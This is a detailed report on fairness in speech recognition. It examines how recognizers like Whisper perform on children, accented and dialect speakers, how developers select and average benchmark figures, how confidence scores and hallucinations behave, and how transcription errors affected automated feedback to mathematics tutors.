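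The same article reports an improvement in overall WER on CSLU Kids, from 26.3% to 25.2%, which is hard to reconcile with its results by grade. WER rose by at least 8 points in ten of the eleven grades, so the overall figure could fall only if kindergarteners had spoken nearly a third of all the words or more. The breakdown by grade is probably the better guide, since a second model, wav2vec 2.0, also got worse in every grade. The causal analysis offers one reason for the higher error rates. Whisper was as sensitive to the number of words in a recording after fine-tuning as before, and conversations with a tutor provide little training on isolated words.

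*CHSER* (2025) found the same weakness in models that correct a recognizer's transcript. A correction model trained only on MyST did well on MyST but substantially raised the WER on the recordings of children reading scripted sentences in CMU Kids and OGI Kids. A model trained on several collections did better in most settings.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on a different style of speech in the same language. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on unscripted speech in African languages raised its average WER on read speech from 36.7% to 42.0% across six languages.

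Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes parameters that the model also needs for other speech, and it doesn't penalize the errors this causes on that speech. *MEUSLI* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which fine-tuning a 28-language model on Ukrainian raised its WER on Spanish from 4.1% to 90.3%. The model also output Ukrainian text for recordings in other languages.

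Updating fewer of a model's parameters preserves more of its accuracy on the original language but improves the new language less. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) compared updating different parts of a model to recognize Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. Updating only the decoder gave a WER of 18.3% on English and a character error rate of 34.7% on Lelepa. Updating only the encoder lowered the Lelepa error rate to 29.9% but raised the English WER to 31.3%.

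Mixing old data with new works better. In the MEUSLI study, adding 1,000 recordings from each original language to the Ukrainian training data let the model keep its accuracy on those languages while learning Ukrainian about as well as before. Such a mixture protects accuracy only on the kinds of speech it contains. A developer who fine-tunes a recognizer on classroom conversations and adds back only adult audiobooks could still get worse results on children reading single words.

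## How developers choose and report accuracy figures

Test sets, like training data, cover only the kinds of speech they contain. Developers usually report a recognizer's accuracy as one average, measured on recordings that other developers also use. That average depends on who speaks in the recordings and how much each speaker counts toward it.

### The human parity claims of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) that their recognizer transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. They used a test set that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2000. In one part, Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the other, CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.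 Each part has 40 speakers and about 21,000 words.

Researchers had often cited 4% as the human error rate on phone conversations, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that number only to a "personal communication", so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of audio a week to a commercial transcription company, where one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. One week, the researchers added the NIST recordings to the batch without comment, to measure professionals doing their normal work. The error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

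IBM's researchers thought 5.9% looked high and ran their own test, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). They hired three transcribers, whom the supplier had picked for the quality of their past work, and a senior transcriber to check their transcripts. The transcribers learned the rules behind the reference transcripts, such as how to write broken-off words. They spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio and listened to it three or four times. The table gives the WER in percent.

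| Transcribed by | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recognizer | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Professionals in Microsoft's study | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's recognizer | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Best transcriber in IBM's study | 5.1 | 6.8 |

Microsoft's recognizer beat Microsoft's transcribers on Switchboard by 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words. It was 0.7 points behind IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard and made about 60% more errors than that transcriber on CallHome. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard and a "distant dream" on CallHome.

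Microsoft measured routine professional work, while IBM measured careful work by selected people who knew the scoring rules. Neither figure is wrong, but "human parity" sounds more like a claim to match the second. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring rules rather than from what the transcribers heard. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference on CallHome mainly to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out, and people working at normal speed tend to skip small words that a strict reference transcript includes.

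Switchboard was also easier for machines because of its test speakers. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and that acoustic models are good at memorizing how particular people talk. To check that they were not just fitting a familiar test, they ran their models on four other NIST sets that researchers had not used for more than a decade. One model had a WER of 7.2% on Switchboard, 12.7% on CallHome and between 9.6% and 10.7% on those four sets.

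So the parity claim held for one set of 40 people, nearly all of whom could have been in the models' training data. In the 2020 audit of commercial services, Microsoft's service had a WER of 15% on white speakers and 27% on Black speakers. The audit tested a commercial service on interviews, while the parity claim was about a research system on phone calls, but anyone who had taken "human parity" as a general description would have expected much lower error rates.

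### A 4.5% error rate and the recordings behind it

On 3 December 2026, Microsoft released a recognizer for 65 languages. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) gives as its first accuracy claim an average WER of 4.5% on the FLEURS test, lower than that of recent models from ElevenLabs, Google and OpenAI.

To make *FLEURS*, Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) at Google and Meta started with 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia that human translators had already put into 101 other languages. Three native speakers read each sentence aloud in each language. Other workers then discarded any recording that didn't match its sentence. The test portion uses 350 of the sentences, so it has at most 1,050 recordings per language, or a little under three hours.

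Conneau and colleagues tried to ensure that at least 30% of the recordings came from each sex. Their collection rules included no such target for age or region. They list the English as American, and Metzger and colleagues inspected it and judged it to be mainstream US English.

These choices exclude most of the speech that recognizers handle badly. A five-year-old can't read a Wikipedia sentence aloud, and someone reading a prepared text won't use dialect grammar such as "he a pastor" or restart a sentence. The native-speaker rule excludes second-language accents, so a Vietnamese speaker can appear in the Vietnamese recordings but not in the English ones. The seven systems that Tay and colleagues tested had average error rates of 4.1% on English FLEURS and 19.9% on English conversations, before the researchers added any noise or distortion.

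Microsoft explains in its footnotes that it calculated the 4.5% by averaging the WER of the recordings within each language, then averaging the results for 64 languages. It left out Serbian because some models write it in Cyrillic and others in Latin script. That is a fair reason, since a correct transcript in the wrong alphabet would have nearly every word marked as an error. Adding a 65th language with a 100% error rate would raise the average from 4.5% to about 6%.

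The same arithmetic means that no single language affects the average much. If the model's WER on English were 20 points higher, the average would rise by only 0.3 points. The footnotes don't mention the text normalization rules, or how Microsoft counted words in languages such as Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. Conneau and colleagues avoided that problem by scoring characters.

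Microsoft also reports first place on a test by the company DavidAI. The test uses unscripted conversations in 21 languages, whereas FLEURS contains only read speech, but the speakers are again native speakers.

### Microsoft's claim about WildASR

Microsoft acknowledges that models with nearly perfect scores on clean tests can struggle with noisy and accented speech. As evidence that its own model handles such speech, it reports that the model had the lowest error rate of any tested on WildASR, the benchmark by Tay and colleagues. The text of the announcement gives no error rate for children, older adults or accented speakers.

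An overall figure for WildASR is a poor measure of accuracy on children, because most of the benchmark tests the effect of sound quality. Tay and colleagues made 13 distorted versions of each of 3,824 clear recordings, which by their counts account for about 50,000 of roughly 63,000 test recordings. Children supply 1,300, or 2%, and English-speaking children supply 300, or 0.5%. If Microsoft used the whole benchmark and gave every recording equal weight, doubling a model's error rate on the English-speaking children from 25% to 50% would raise its overall rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The children would count for more if Microsoft averaged the categories instead, but the text doesn't explain the weighting.

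Microsoft also calls WildASR a "synthetic dataset". Tay and colleagues stress that all the source audio is real human speech, and that they added the distortions afterwards. They did not distort the recordings of children, older adults and accented speakers. Recognizers can do far better on synthetic speech, as Whisper did on computer-generated children's voices. A buyer who reads "synthetic" may therefore think the test is weaker evidence about real children than it is, and may not ask for the figures.

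### Accuracy across languages as evidence about accents

Several developers say their models handle accents, but the evidence they offer is often accuracy across languages. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 1 Model Card* describes the model as accurate in all 25 languages it supports, and therefore "resilient to a wide range of accents or speaking styles". That doesn't follow, because a model can accurately transcribe native Hindi speakers in Hindi and native English speakers in English, and still make many errors when Hindi speakers talk in English.

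Google similarly describes Gemini 3.5 Transcribe on its DeepMind product page, *AI transcription*, as "smoothly navigating regional accents and local dialects" in major languages including English. The accuracy figures on the page are two FLEURS averages, 5.04% for recorded audio and 5.50% for live audio, "across a set of top languages and locales" that Google doesn't name there.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers a translation model and the two transcription models. It has no accuracy figures and refers readers to a separate document. Google warns that language detection "can struggle with non-native accents", but only for the translation model. For the transcription models, it lists hallucinations and occasional slowness as limitations. All three models derive from Gemini 3 Pro, which had an 18.2% error rate on English-speaking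 children in WildASR, so a warning about children would also have been appropriate.

OpenAI announced its latest recognizers in a forum post, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, and described them as more accurate "across accents and languages". The post gives two average error rates for the live model and none for any accent. On Common Voice, a public test, the average over 22 languages was 19.70%, compared with 20.33% for the previous model. On a test called Real-World Audio Recording, the average over nine languages was 9.60%, compared with 11.65%. These are relative reductions of about 3% and 18%. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 19.70% figure, which looks bad beside its competitors' numbers.

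The table collects the figures that developers and one independent testing company, Artificial Analysis, give for the newest models.

| Model | Test | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | FLEURS, 64 languages | 4.5 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | FLEURS, 60 languages | 5.2 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | FLEURS, "top 25 languages" | 3.4 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Artificial Analysis | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | FLEURS, "top languages and locales" | 5.04 |
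| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Artificial Analysis | 2.6 |
| GPT-Transcribe | Artificial Analysis | 3.31 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | Common Voice, 22 languages | 19.70 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | Real-World Audio Recording, nine languages | 9.60 |

On the same benchmark, Microsoft AI reports 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2 in its launch post, *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), and 3.4% on a product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*. The difference shows how much the choice of languages matters. For the same reason, readers can't compare Google's 5.04% with Microsoft's 4.5% until they know which languages Google included.

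### Public leaderboards

A leaderboard avoids this problem because one organization runs every model on the same recordings. The developer also doesn't choose which competitors to include. Microsoft reported that its first model, MAI-Transcribe-1, had the lowest WER on FLEURS among five systems, including ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) placed the same model fourth, with a WER of 3.0%, and Scribe v2 first, with 2.3%. The two models in between, Mistral's Voxtral Small and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not in Microsoft's comparison.

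Developers quote such rankings as well as their own tests. Google's launch post, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, cites the Artificial Analysis score of 2.6%. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports the 3.31% for OpenAI's model, which is 0.7 points better than the year-old model it replaces.

A leaderboard still averages over whichever speakers its organizers chose. According to the blog Build Fast with AI, the current Artificial Analysis test has about eight hours of audio from three datasets. One comes from VoxPopuli, which contains speeches in the European Parliament, and another from Earnings-22, which contains calls in which companies around the world present their results. Both include plenty of second-language English, so the test covers accents to some extent. But the speakers in them are politicians, executives and financial analysts,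 and the organizers combine everyone's results into one score. Eight hours of speech is only about 70,000 words, so a gap of 0.1 points between two models is about 70 words.

### Twelve of 61 evaluations

Metzger and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for the 16 systems in their study and listed every dataset that the developers had used to measure accuracy in English. Of 61 evaluations, 12 used a dataset built with a variety of English accents in mind.

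| System | Organization | Evaluations | With a variety of accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | OpenAI | 14 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | Nvidia | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSpeech | Mozilla | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen-Audio | Alibaba | 3 | 1 |
| OWSM | Carnegie Mellon University | 8 | 1 |
| Chirp 3 | Google | 9 | 1 |
| MMS | Meta | 5 | 0 |
| Omnilingual | Meta | 5 | 0 |
| WavLM | Microsoft | 1 | 0 |
| SeamlessM4T | Meta | 1 | 0 |

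Every developer tested mainstream US English, and many tested it in several settings, such as audiobooks, phone calls and lectures.

The count is rough. Metzger and colleagues didn't treat CORAAL, the archive of African American English, as an accent dataset. If they had, Whisper would have five accent datasets and the total would be 13. Some of the reports are also older than the systems. The entry for DeepSpeech, a system from 2021, relies on a 2016 paper. The entry for Chirp 3, a system from October 2025, relies on a 2023 Google paper, so Google may have run accent tests on Chirp 3 that the count leaves out.

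In another way, 12 is too high, because it counts datasets and not results for each accent. A developer who tests on the AMI meeting recordings, where most speakers are not native speakers of English, is counted even if the report gives one WER for all the meetings. The number of reports that compare accents is therefore probably smaller.

OpenAI's 2022 report on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, comes closest to showing who gets good transcripts. OpenAI tested the model on CORAAL and on the Artie Bias Corpus, which labels speakers by age, gender and 17 English accents. It also published FLEURS results for each language instead of one average. The WER of the second large version was 7.3% in Catalan, 13.8% in Danish, 36.7% in Afrikaans and 104.1% in Bengali, so a Bengali speaker could see that the model was useless to them. The recent launch posts give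 a single number instead of a list like this, though it is unfair to expect a short post to be as detailed as a technical report.

### How a large average conceals a small group

The average WER on a mixed test set weights each group by its share of the words, so a small group can have a very high error rate without changing the average much.

Metzger and colleagues note that VoxPopuli has 29 hours of transcribed English with European accents, out of about 1,800 transcribed hours in all languages, or 1.6%. If the WER on the accented English rose from 10% to 50%, the average WER over the whole collection would rise by 0.6 percentage points.

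This also affects what developers build, because they keep changes that lower the average. Suppose a new training method cuts the WER by half a point for everyone else and raises it by 30 points for the accented speakers. The first change lowers the average by 0.984 × 0.5, or 0.492 points, and the second raises it by 0.016 × 30, or 0.480 points. The average falls by 0.012 points, so a developer who looks only at the average will adopt the method.

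An average can dilute the results for accented speakers twice. Meta tested MMS on all of Common Voice, across languages. English is one part of that collection, and people with less common accents are a small part of the English. Metzger and colleagues argue that such an average can't show how well a model handles accents.

Benchmarks have been compared to regression tests, which programmers run after changing software to check that nothing has stopped working. The developers of MMS, whose main aim was to add languages, used standard benchmarks to show that accuracy elsewhere hadn't fallen too far. They didn't test MMS on accented English, so this check could not have caught its 65-point loss on Nkore speakers.

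### Why developers use the same benchmarks

Developers have good reasons to rely on a few shared datasets, and the most important is comparability. A WER means little without another system's WER on the same recordings. Conneau and colleagues published their sentences with the punctuation already removed so that different teams would score them in the same way. Tay and colleagues criticize the standard benchmarks but also credit them with driving progress by making comparison fair. A developer's private test may be closer to real use, but nobody outside the company can repeat it.

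Researchers have also used shared benchmarks to promote fairness across languages. Before FLEURS, most public test sets covered between 8 and 60 languages, and Conneau and colleagues wanted to encourage speech technology for the languages left out. Metzger and colleagues call this aim reasonable but object that covering more languages has become a substitute for covering more ways of speaking each one.

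Developers also can't easily get more recordings of children, because children can't consent for themselves and the recordings often come with restrictive licences. These limits explain why there is no large shared benchmark better than they explain why developers publish no figure at all, since a developer can test its own model on its own computers without sending a child's voice to another company. However, some licences may still rule out commercial use.

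A shortage of data is a weaker excuse for not reporting accuracy on accented speech. Metzger and colleagues found 39 datasets that might have suited their study. They used only four, because many of the others had no accent labels, no native speakers for comparison, or too much noise, and because some requests for access were still pending. But those four are enough to calculate a WER for more than 20 varieties of English.

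Developers can also compare systems on separate groups of speakers instead of a single average. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) is a shared test with 690 hours of human-transcribed speech, including separate parts for six English accents, six Chinese dialects, children and older adults. It reports that the accuracy of leading models and commercial services fell significantly in these settings. Any developer with access to the test could publish an error rate for children beside its average without recording children itself.

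## What wrong transcripts do to people and to systems that rely on them

A wrong word in a transcript usually looks just like a right one. Recognizers output fluent text even when the recording is noisy or people talk over each other, a problem that *RAS* (2026) tries to measure. Whisper turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", which is ordinary English, so someone reading the transcript without the recording has no reason to doubt it. Software that summarizes the transcript will process it like any other text.

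### Confidence scores

Many recognizers can attach a confidence score to each word, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the word is correct. Software can calculate the score by combining the decoder's probabilities for the pieces of the word. Deepgram describes its scores as calibrated, which means about 93% of words scored 0.93 are correct.

The probability a decoder assigns to a word is an imperfect measure of whether the word is correct, because a word that fits the earlier text well can get a high probability even if the audio was unclear. A recognizer may therefore assign a high probability to "he's a pastor" when the speaker said "he a pastor".

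*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) tested how well the confidence scores of end-to-end speech recognizers reveal mistakes. Transcripts with higher average confidence had clearly lower word error rates. The link was much weaker for individual words, because most words got high scores whether they were right or wrong. Flagging every word below the best threshold still missed about half of the errors, and about half of the flagged words were correct. When people corrected transcripts, they fixed about 50% of the errors whether or not the software highlighted low-confidence words.

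Noise makes confidence scores less trustworthy. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that in heavy noise, 10% to 20% of the pieces of text Whisper output were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7.

There is less evidence on whether confidence scores work equally well for every group of speakers. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) uses average confidence as well as WER to compare groups, because confidence requires no human transcripts. This can help find groups with poor transcripts, but it will miss a group whose words the recognizer gets wrong with high confidence. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), confidence varied with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the model. In angry, neutral and sad speech, it rose with length, as accuracy did. That is mildly encouraging for children, who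 often speak in short utterances, but the study compared emotions, not ages or accents. It is still an open question whether confidence falls as much for a misrecognized dialect speaker as for a misrecognized standard speaker.

### Leaving words out

A system abstains when it withholds an output because its confidence is too low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines the standard version, in which the system outputs a prediction only if its confidence is at least a set threshold.

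Abstention, in which a recognizer withholds words it is unsure of, can make a gap between groups worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recognizer transcribes 100 words from standard speakers and 100 from dialect speakers, and gets 10 and 20 of them wrong. It then withholds every word with a confidence score below 0.7. This removes 10 correct words from each group, along with 8 of the 10 errors on standard speakers but only 8 of the 20 on dialect speakers, because the recognizer was confident about the rest. Standard speakers now have 2 errors in 82 words, or 2.4%, and dialect speakers have 12 in 82, or 14.6%. The dialect speakers' error rate has gone from twice that of standard speakers to six times.

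A developer could set a stricter threshold for dialect speakers, but their transcripts would then have more gaps. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off for text models answering exam questions. If every group must have the same maximum error rate, a group that starts with more errors gets fewer answers.

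The usual way of scoring recognizers also discourages abstention. Leaving out a word counts as one deletion, while a one-word guess that is right with probability p adds 1 − p expected errors. Guessing therefore gives a lower expected WER than leaving a blank, even when p is only 5%. *RAS* proposes a measure that accounts for abstention and a method that lets a recognizer withhold part of an utterance instead of all of it.

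The model in *Beyond WER* (2026), built for accented conversation, flags whether speech is comprehensible and returns an empty transcript if it isn't. *Pisets* (2026), a recognizer for lectures and interviews, finds doubtful words by comparing transcripts instead of relying on a single model's probabilities. It compares Whisper's output with that of wav2vec 2.0, and with Whisper's own output on a stretched copy of the recording, and treats words that differ as possible errors.

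Another option is to ask the speaker targeted questions about doubtful words, as *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes. The paper's ethics statement warns that people with under-represented accents may face more interruptions and do more of the correcting, though the researchers haven't measured this.

### Text that nobody said

Hallucinations are the hardest errors to catch by reading, since the invented text may have no connection with anything in the recording. They are most common when the sound is weak or absent. At each step the decoder has to output either more text or a marker that ends the transcript. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the sound is weak or absent, this choice depends mostly on what text usually comes next, and the decoder was trained almost entirely to produce text.

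The training data probably make this worse. OpenAI collected Whisper's recordings from the internet without checking them by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) suggests that stretches of silence or music came with arbitrary text, so the model learned to associate them with it. This would explain why Whisper produces stock phrases such as "thank you for watching", which often end online videos.

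In 2024, Allison Koenecke and other researchers drew attention to the problem by running more than 13,000 audio clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, which has recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and of people without it. According to Zolkepli's summary of the results, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38%, or roughly 50 transcripts, were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence or invented facts about people. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

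Zolkepli's own tests used recordings with no speech, so the correct transcript was always empty. The large version of Whisper output words on 26 of 42 clips of room noise (61.9%) and on 97.0% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a lower figure, in which the same model output text on 40.3% of non-speech recordings. Zolkepli ran Whisper without one of its fallback steps for bad transcripts, and results also depend on whether a lone full stop counts as text.

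Training a model to output no text when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. The table compares three models on the silent clips and on a set of stock phrases spoken by a speech generator.

| Model | Silent clips with invented words (%) | Spoken phrases recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, large | 61.9 | 69.8 |
| Malay fine-tune, trained with added non-speech audio | 16.7 | 41.1 |
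| Zolkepli's best fine-tune | 2.4 | 82.7 |

The Malay model learned to output less text in general, and it output nothing for 58% of the clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli's model did better because its training data included the same phrases both as text to leave out when nobody spoke them and as text to transcribe when somebody did. However, its 2.4% is one clip out of 42, and it still invented words on 47.8% of a larger set of real recordings without voices.

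Many services run a voice activity detector, software that finds speech and cuts out everything else before the recording reaches the recognizer. This prevents the recognizer from producing text for silence, but the detector can also cut out quiet speakers. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a Whisper system had a word error rate of 10.1% on whispered speech when it received all the audio. When a common detector called Silero removed what it classified as silence, the error rate was 51.4%, and nearly 45% of the words were missing. With another detector, TEN, the error rate was 10.7%, so the loss depends heavily on which detector a developer picks.

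### Short, cut-off and interrupted speech

Hallucinations also occur when somebody is speaking. Tay and colleagues used a language model to judge whether transcripts had invented content. For English utterances of fewer than six words, the share that did ranged from 20.5% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 38.5% for Scribe V1. For recordings that they had cut off in mid-sentence or mid-word, it ranged from 6.1% to 12.4%.

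Short utterances are hard to transcribe, possibly because they contain little sound to go on, voice activity detectors are more likely to clip them, and developers often remove very short recordings from the training data. When a recording is cut off, the decoder may complete the sentence with likely words. If a user says "delete" to an assistant that can act on files and the transcript contains "delete all", the inserted word could lead the assistant to delete files the user wanted to keep.

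Gaps within speech had the largest effect. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of noise, each less than half a second long, between fragments of English conversation. The average WER of the seven systems rose by 68 percentage points, to 87.6%. The same insertions raised it by only 2.5 points on sentences read aloud. Tests on read sentences could therefore underestimate this kind of failure for people who pause often in conversation, including many second-language speakers.

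Some recognizers invent fluent text less readily. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 WildASR recordings through two Nvidia models whose decoders rely much less on language than Whisper's does. A simple rule flagged transcripts that diverged completely from the reference. A language model then classified 1 of the 185 flagged transcripts from one model, and 8 of 116 from the other, as fluent inventions. Most of the rest were ordinary recognition errors in short sentences. The rule missed some inventions, but the researchers estimated that the second model's total was still below 1% of the recordings.

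Sayed and colleagues then disabled the last block of each encoder to see what happens when the decoder loses its link to the sound. The models produced garbled fragments or endless repetition, and none of the 354 outputs the researchers judged was fluent invented text. Apparently, a decoder that loses the audio invents plausible sentences only if it also has a strong model of language.

Ordinary benchmarks seldom reveal any of this. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for obvious failures and found them in 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which contains unedited YouTube sound, but in 0.05% of the clips from VoxPopuli, which contains parliamentary speeches.

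### How errors changed the assessment of tutors

Transcription errors matter more when another program uses the transcript to assess the speaker. *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors through a system that gives feedback to mathematics tutors in the United States, who teach small groups of ninth-graders over video. Whisper transcribes what the tutors say, and a classifier labels each utterance with one of six "talk moves" that help pupils learn, or with none. For example, one move is asking pupils whether they agree with a classmate's answer. Tutors and their coaches then see how often the tutor used each move.

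The researchers matched utterances by Black and white tutors on gender, approximate age, length and sound quality. Whisper's word error rate was 48% for the Black tutors and 39% for the white tutors. The researchers then compared talk-move counts for 13 tutors from each group, based on about 7,300 utterances. The table shows the percentage of utterances that contained a talk move.

| Who or what did the counting | White tutors | Black tutors |
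|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 23.3 | 27.1 |
| Classifier, from human transcripts | 22.2 | 25.5 |
| Classifier, from Whisper transcripts | 19.8 | 20.2 |

With human transcripts, the classifier counted more talk moves for Black tutors than for white tutors, as the human coders had. With Whisper's transcripts, that difference almost disappeared. The classifier's count was about a quarter lower than the human coders' for Black tutors and about 15% lower for white tutors. A coach who looked only at the automatic feedback would have thought the two groups were about equally good.

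The difference between the groups in the human coding was not quite statistically significant, and talk moves are only one measure of teaching. But the researchers' main finding depends on the machine transcripts removing more credit from one group than the other, not on Black tutors being better. The classifier's accuracy also fell more for Black tutors when Whisper replaced the human transcriber. Its F1 score dropped from 0.66 to 0.51 for Black tutors and from 0.64 to 0.54 for white tutors.

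Ezema and colleagues then fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from each group. The WER on the talk-move recordings fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors, which reduced the gap from 12 points to 7. The classifier's F1 score rose to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors.

F1 here gives rare talk moves the same weight as common ones, so that result doesn't show that the bias reversed. Per utterance, the odds of a wrong label were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors after fine-tuning, compared with 1.50 before it and 1.31 with human transcripts, which was not significantly different from equal odds. Fine-tuning therefore removed somewhat more than half of the extra error Whisper had introduced. The fine-tuning data came from the same pool of tutors as the test data, so the benefit might be smaller for newly hired tutors.

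The researchers also tried training the classifier on Whisper's transcripts as well as human ones, to make it handle transcription errors better. The F1 score rose by 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for white tutors, so the gap narrowed mostly because the classifier got worse for white tutors.

This program uses the feedback to coach staff, not to evaluate them. An employer who used the same counts for pay or promotion would penalize Black tutors for the recognizer's mistakes.

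### Classrooms, clinics and job interviews

Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) lists other settings where decisions depend on transcripts, including oral reading tests, notes from doctors' visits and the scoring of job interviews. The evidence of harm in these settings is weaker than the evidence from the tutoring study.

Language-teaching software can use a recognizer's confidence in each speech sound to judge a student's pronunciation. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* reports that native and non-native children speaking Dutch had similar average scores for most sounds. Both groups scored low on "g", which occurred mostly in English words because Dutch lacks the sound. Native children averaged 34 out of 100 and non-native children 45, so a program that graded children on this sound would penalize native speakers more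 than learners.

Transcription errors can also make people think less of a speaker. In an experiment, *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles made viewers rate both the speaker and the content lower. A lecturer with an accent may therefore be rated lower because of the recognizer's mistakes, even though the audience can hear the lecture.

The AphasiaBank study is the clearest warning for medicine. A clinician who relies on a transcript to judge a patient's speech could mistake an invented sentence for a symptom or a sign of recovery. Ezema and colleagues cite research in which older Black adults had trouble getting health information from Google Home and had to change how they spoke.

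The scale of AI interviewing is easier to document than its effect on particular candidates. Ansari, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from more than 300,000 job interviews that an AI system conducted. In such systems, a recognizer transcribes the candidate's answer, and an LLM responds to the transcript and may use it to assess the candidate's skills. The study compares combinations of these components, and three of its authors work for micro1, a company that provides such interviews. The study doesn't show that accented candidates score lower. But if a recognizer replaces a technical term with an everyday word, the LLM can only assess the incorrect transcript.

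### When the words are right and the score still differs

A perfect transcript would remove the accent, since "I led a team of six" is the same text whoever says it. A system that sends only text to an LLM can treat speakers differently only because of transcription errors or the speakers' choice of words. An audio language model receives a representation of the sound, so its response can depend on the accent even if it could transcribe every word correctly. To detect this, researchers compare responses to the same script in different voices.

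*VIBE* (2026) applies this kind of test to open-ended tasks and measures how much each model's responses shift with the speaker's accent. On L2-ARCTIC, the average shift was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. Models ranked similarly on a second collection with different accents, so the differences between them probably don't come from the particular recordings used. The low figure for candidate review is an average over models, so it may not hold for the model an employer uses. One model, DeSTA, was the most biased on four of the five tasks.

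The effect can be hard to notice because the responses remain polite. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared responses to six accents, and 88% of the respectfulness comparisons were ties, but the advice differed in helpfulness. LFM2-Audio's helpfulness score was 0.59 points lower for an Eastern European accent than for a southern British one. For Qwen3-Omni, the spread across accents was only 0.14 points. When an LLM judge had to pick the best and worst responses from a group, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream US English. The bias therefore seems real in some models but small on average.

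Other irrelevant details can change a model's answers. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models and found them fairly robust to the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language and the order of the answer options. A company testing a scoring system for accent bias has to hold such details constant, or it may blame the accent for a change caused by the order of the options.

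### What misrecognized speakers do

Most people respond to a misrecognition by trying again. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented varieties of English in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson between 2023 and 2025. Respondents could choose more than one answer about what they do when voice technology fails. The survey included the detailed options on speech at only three of the four sites, so the percentages for those options are out of 129 people.

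| Response to a failure | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeat themselves | 82.8 |
| Speak louder | 72.9 |
| Slow down | 71.3 |
| Enunciate more | 66.7 |
| Change words or phrases | 59.7 |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8 |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 26.5 |
| Ask another person to do it | 21.9 |

Some respondents switch to another variety of English. A participant on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another described speaking slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, which worked but felt awkward. In Atlanta, an earlier version of the survey had a single broad option for people who change how they speak, and 58.1% chose it.

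The failures also affect how people feel about their own speech. Among respondents, 53.5% reported feeling excluded because of their culture, ethnicity or race, and 27.4% felt self-conscious about how they talk. Several blamed themselves even though they knew the technology was at fault. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

The survey can't show how much more of this work dialect speakers do than other people, because it had no comparison group and the researchers recruited through flyers, advertisements and community contacts. Anyone who uses a voice assistant sometimes has to repeat a command. In Tucson, 80% said they stop using the technology, but that group had only 25 people. It is also unclear how many respondents gave up for good and how many finished the task another way.

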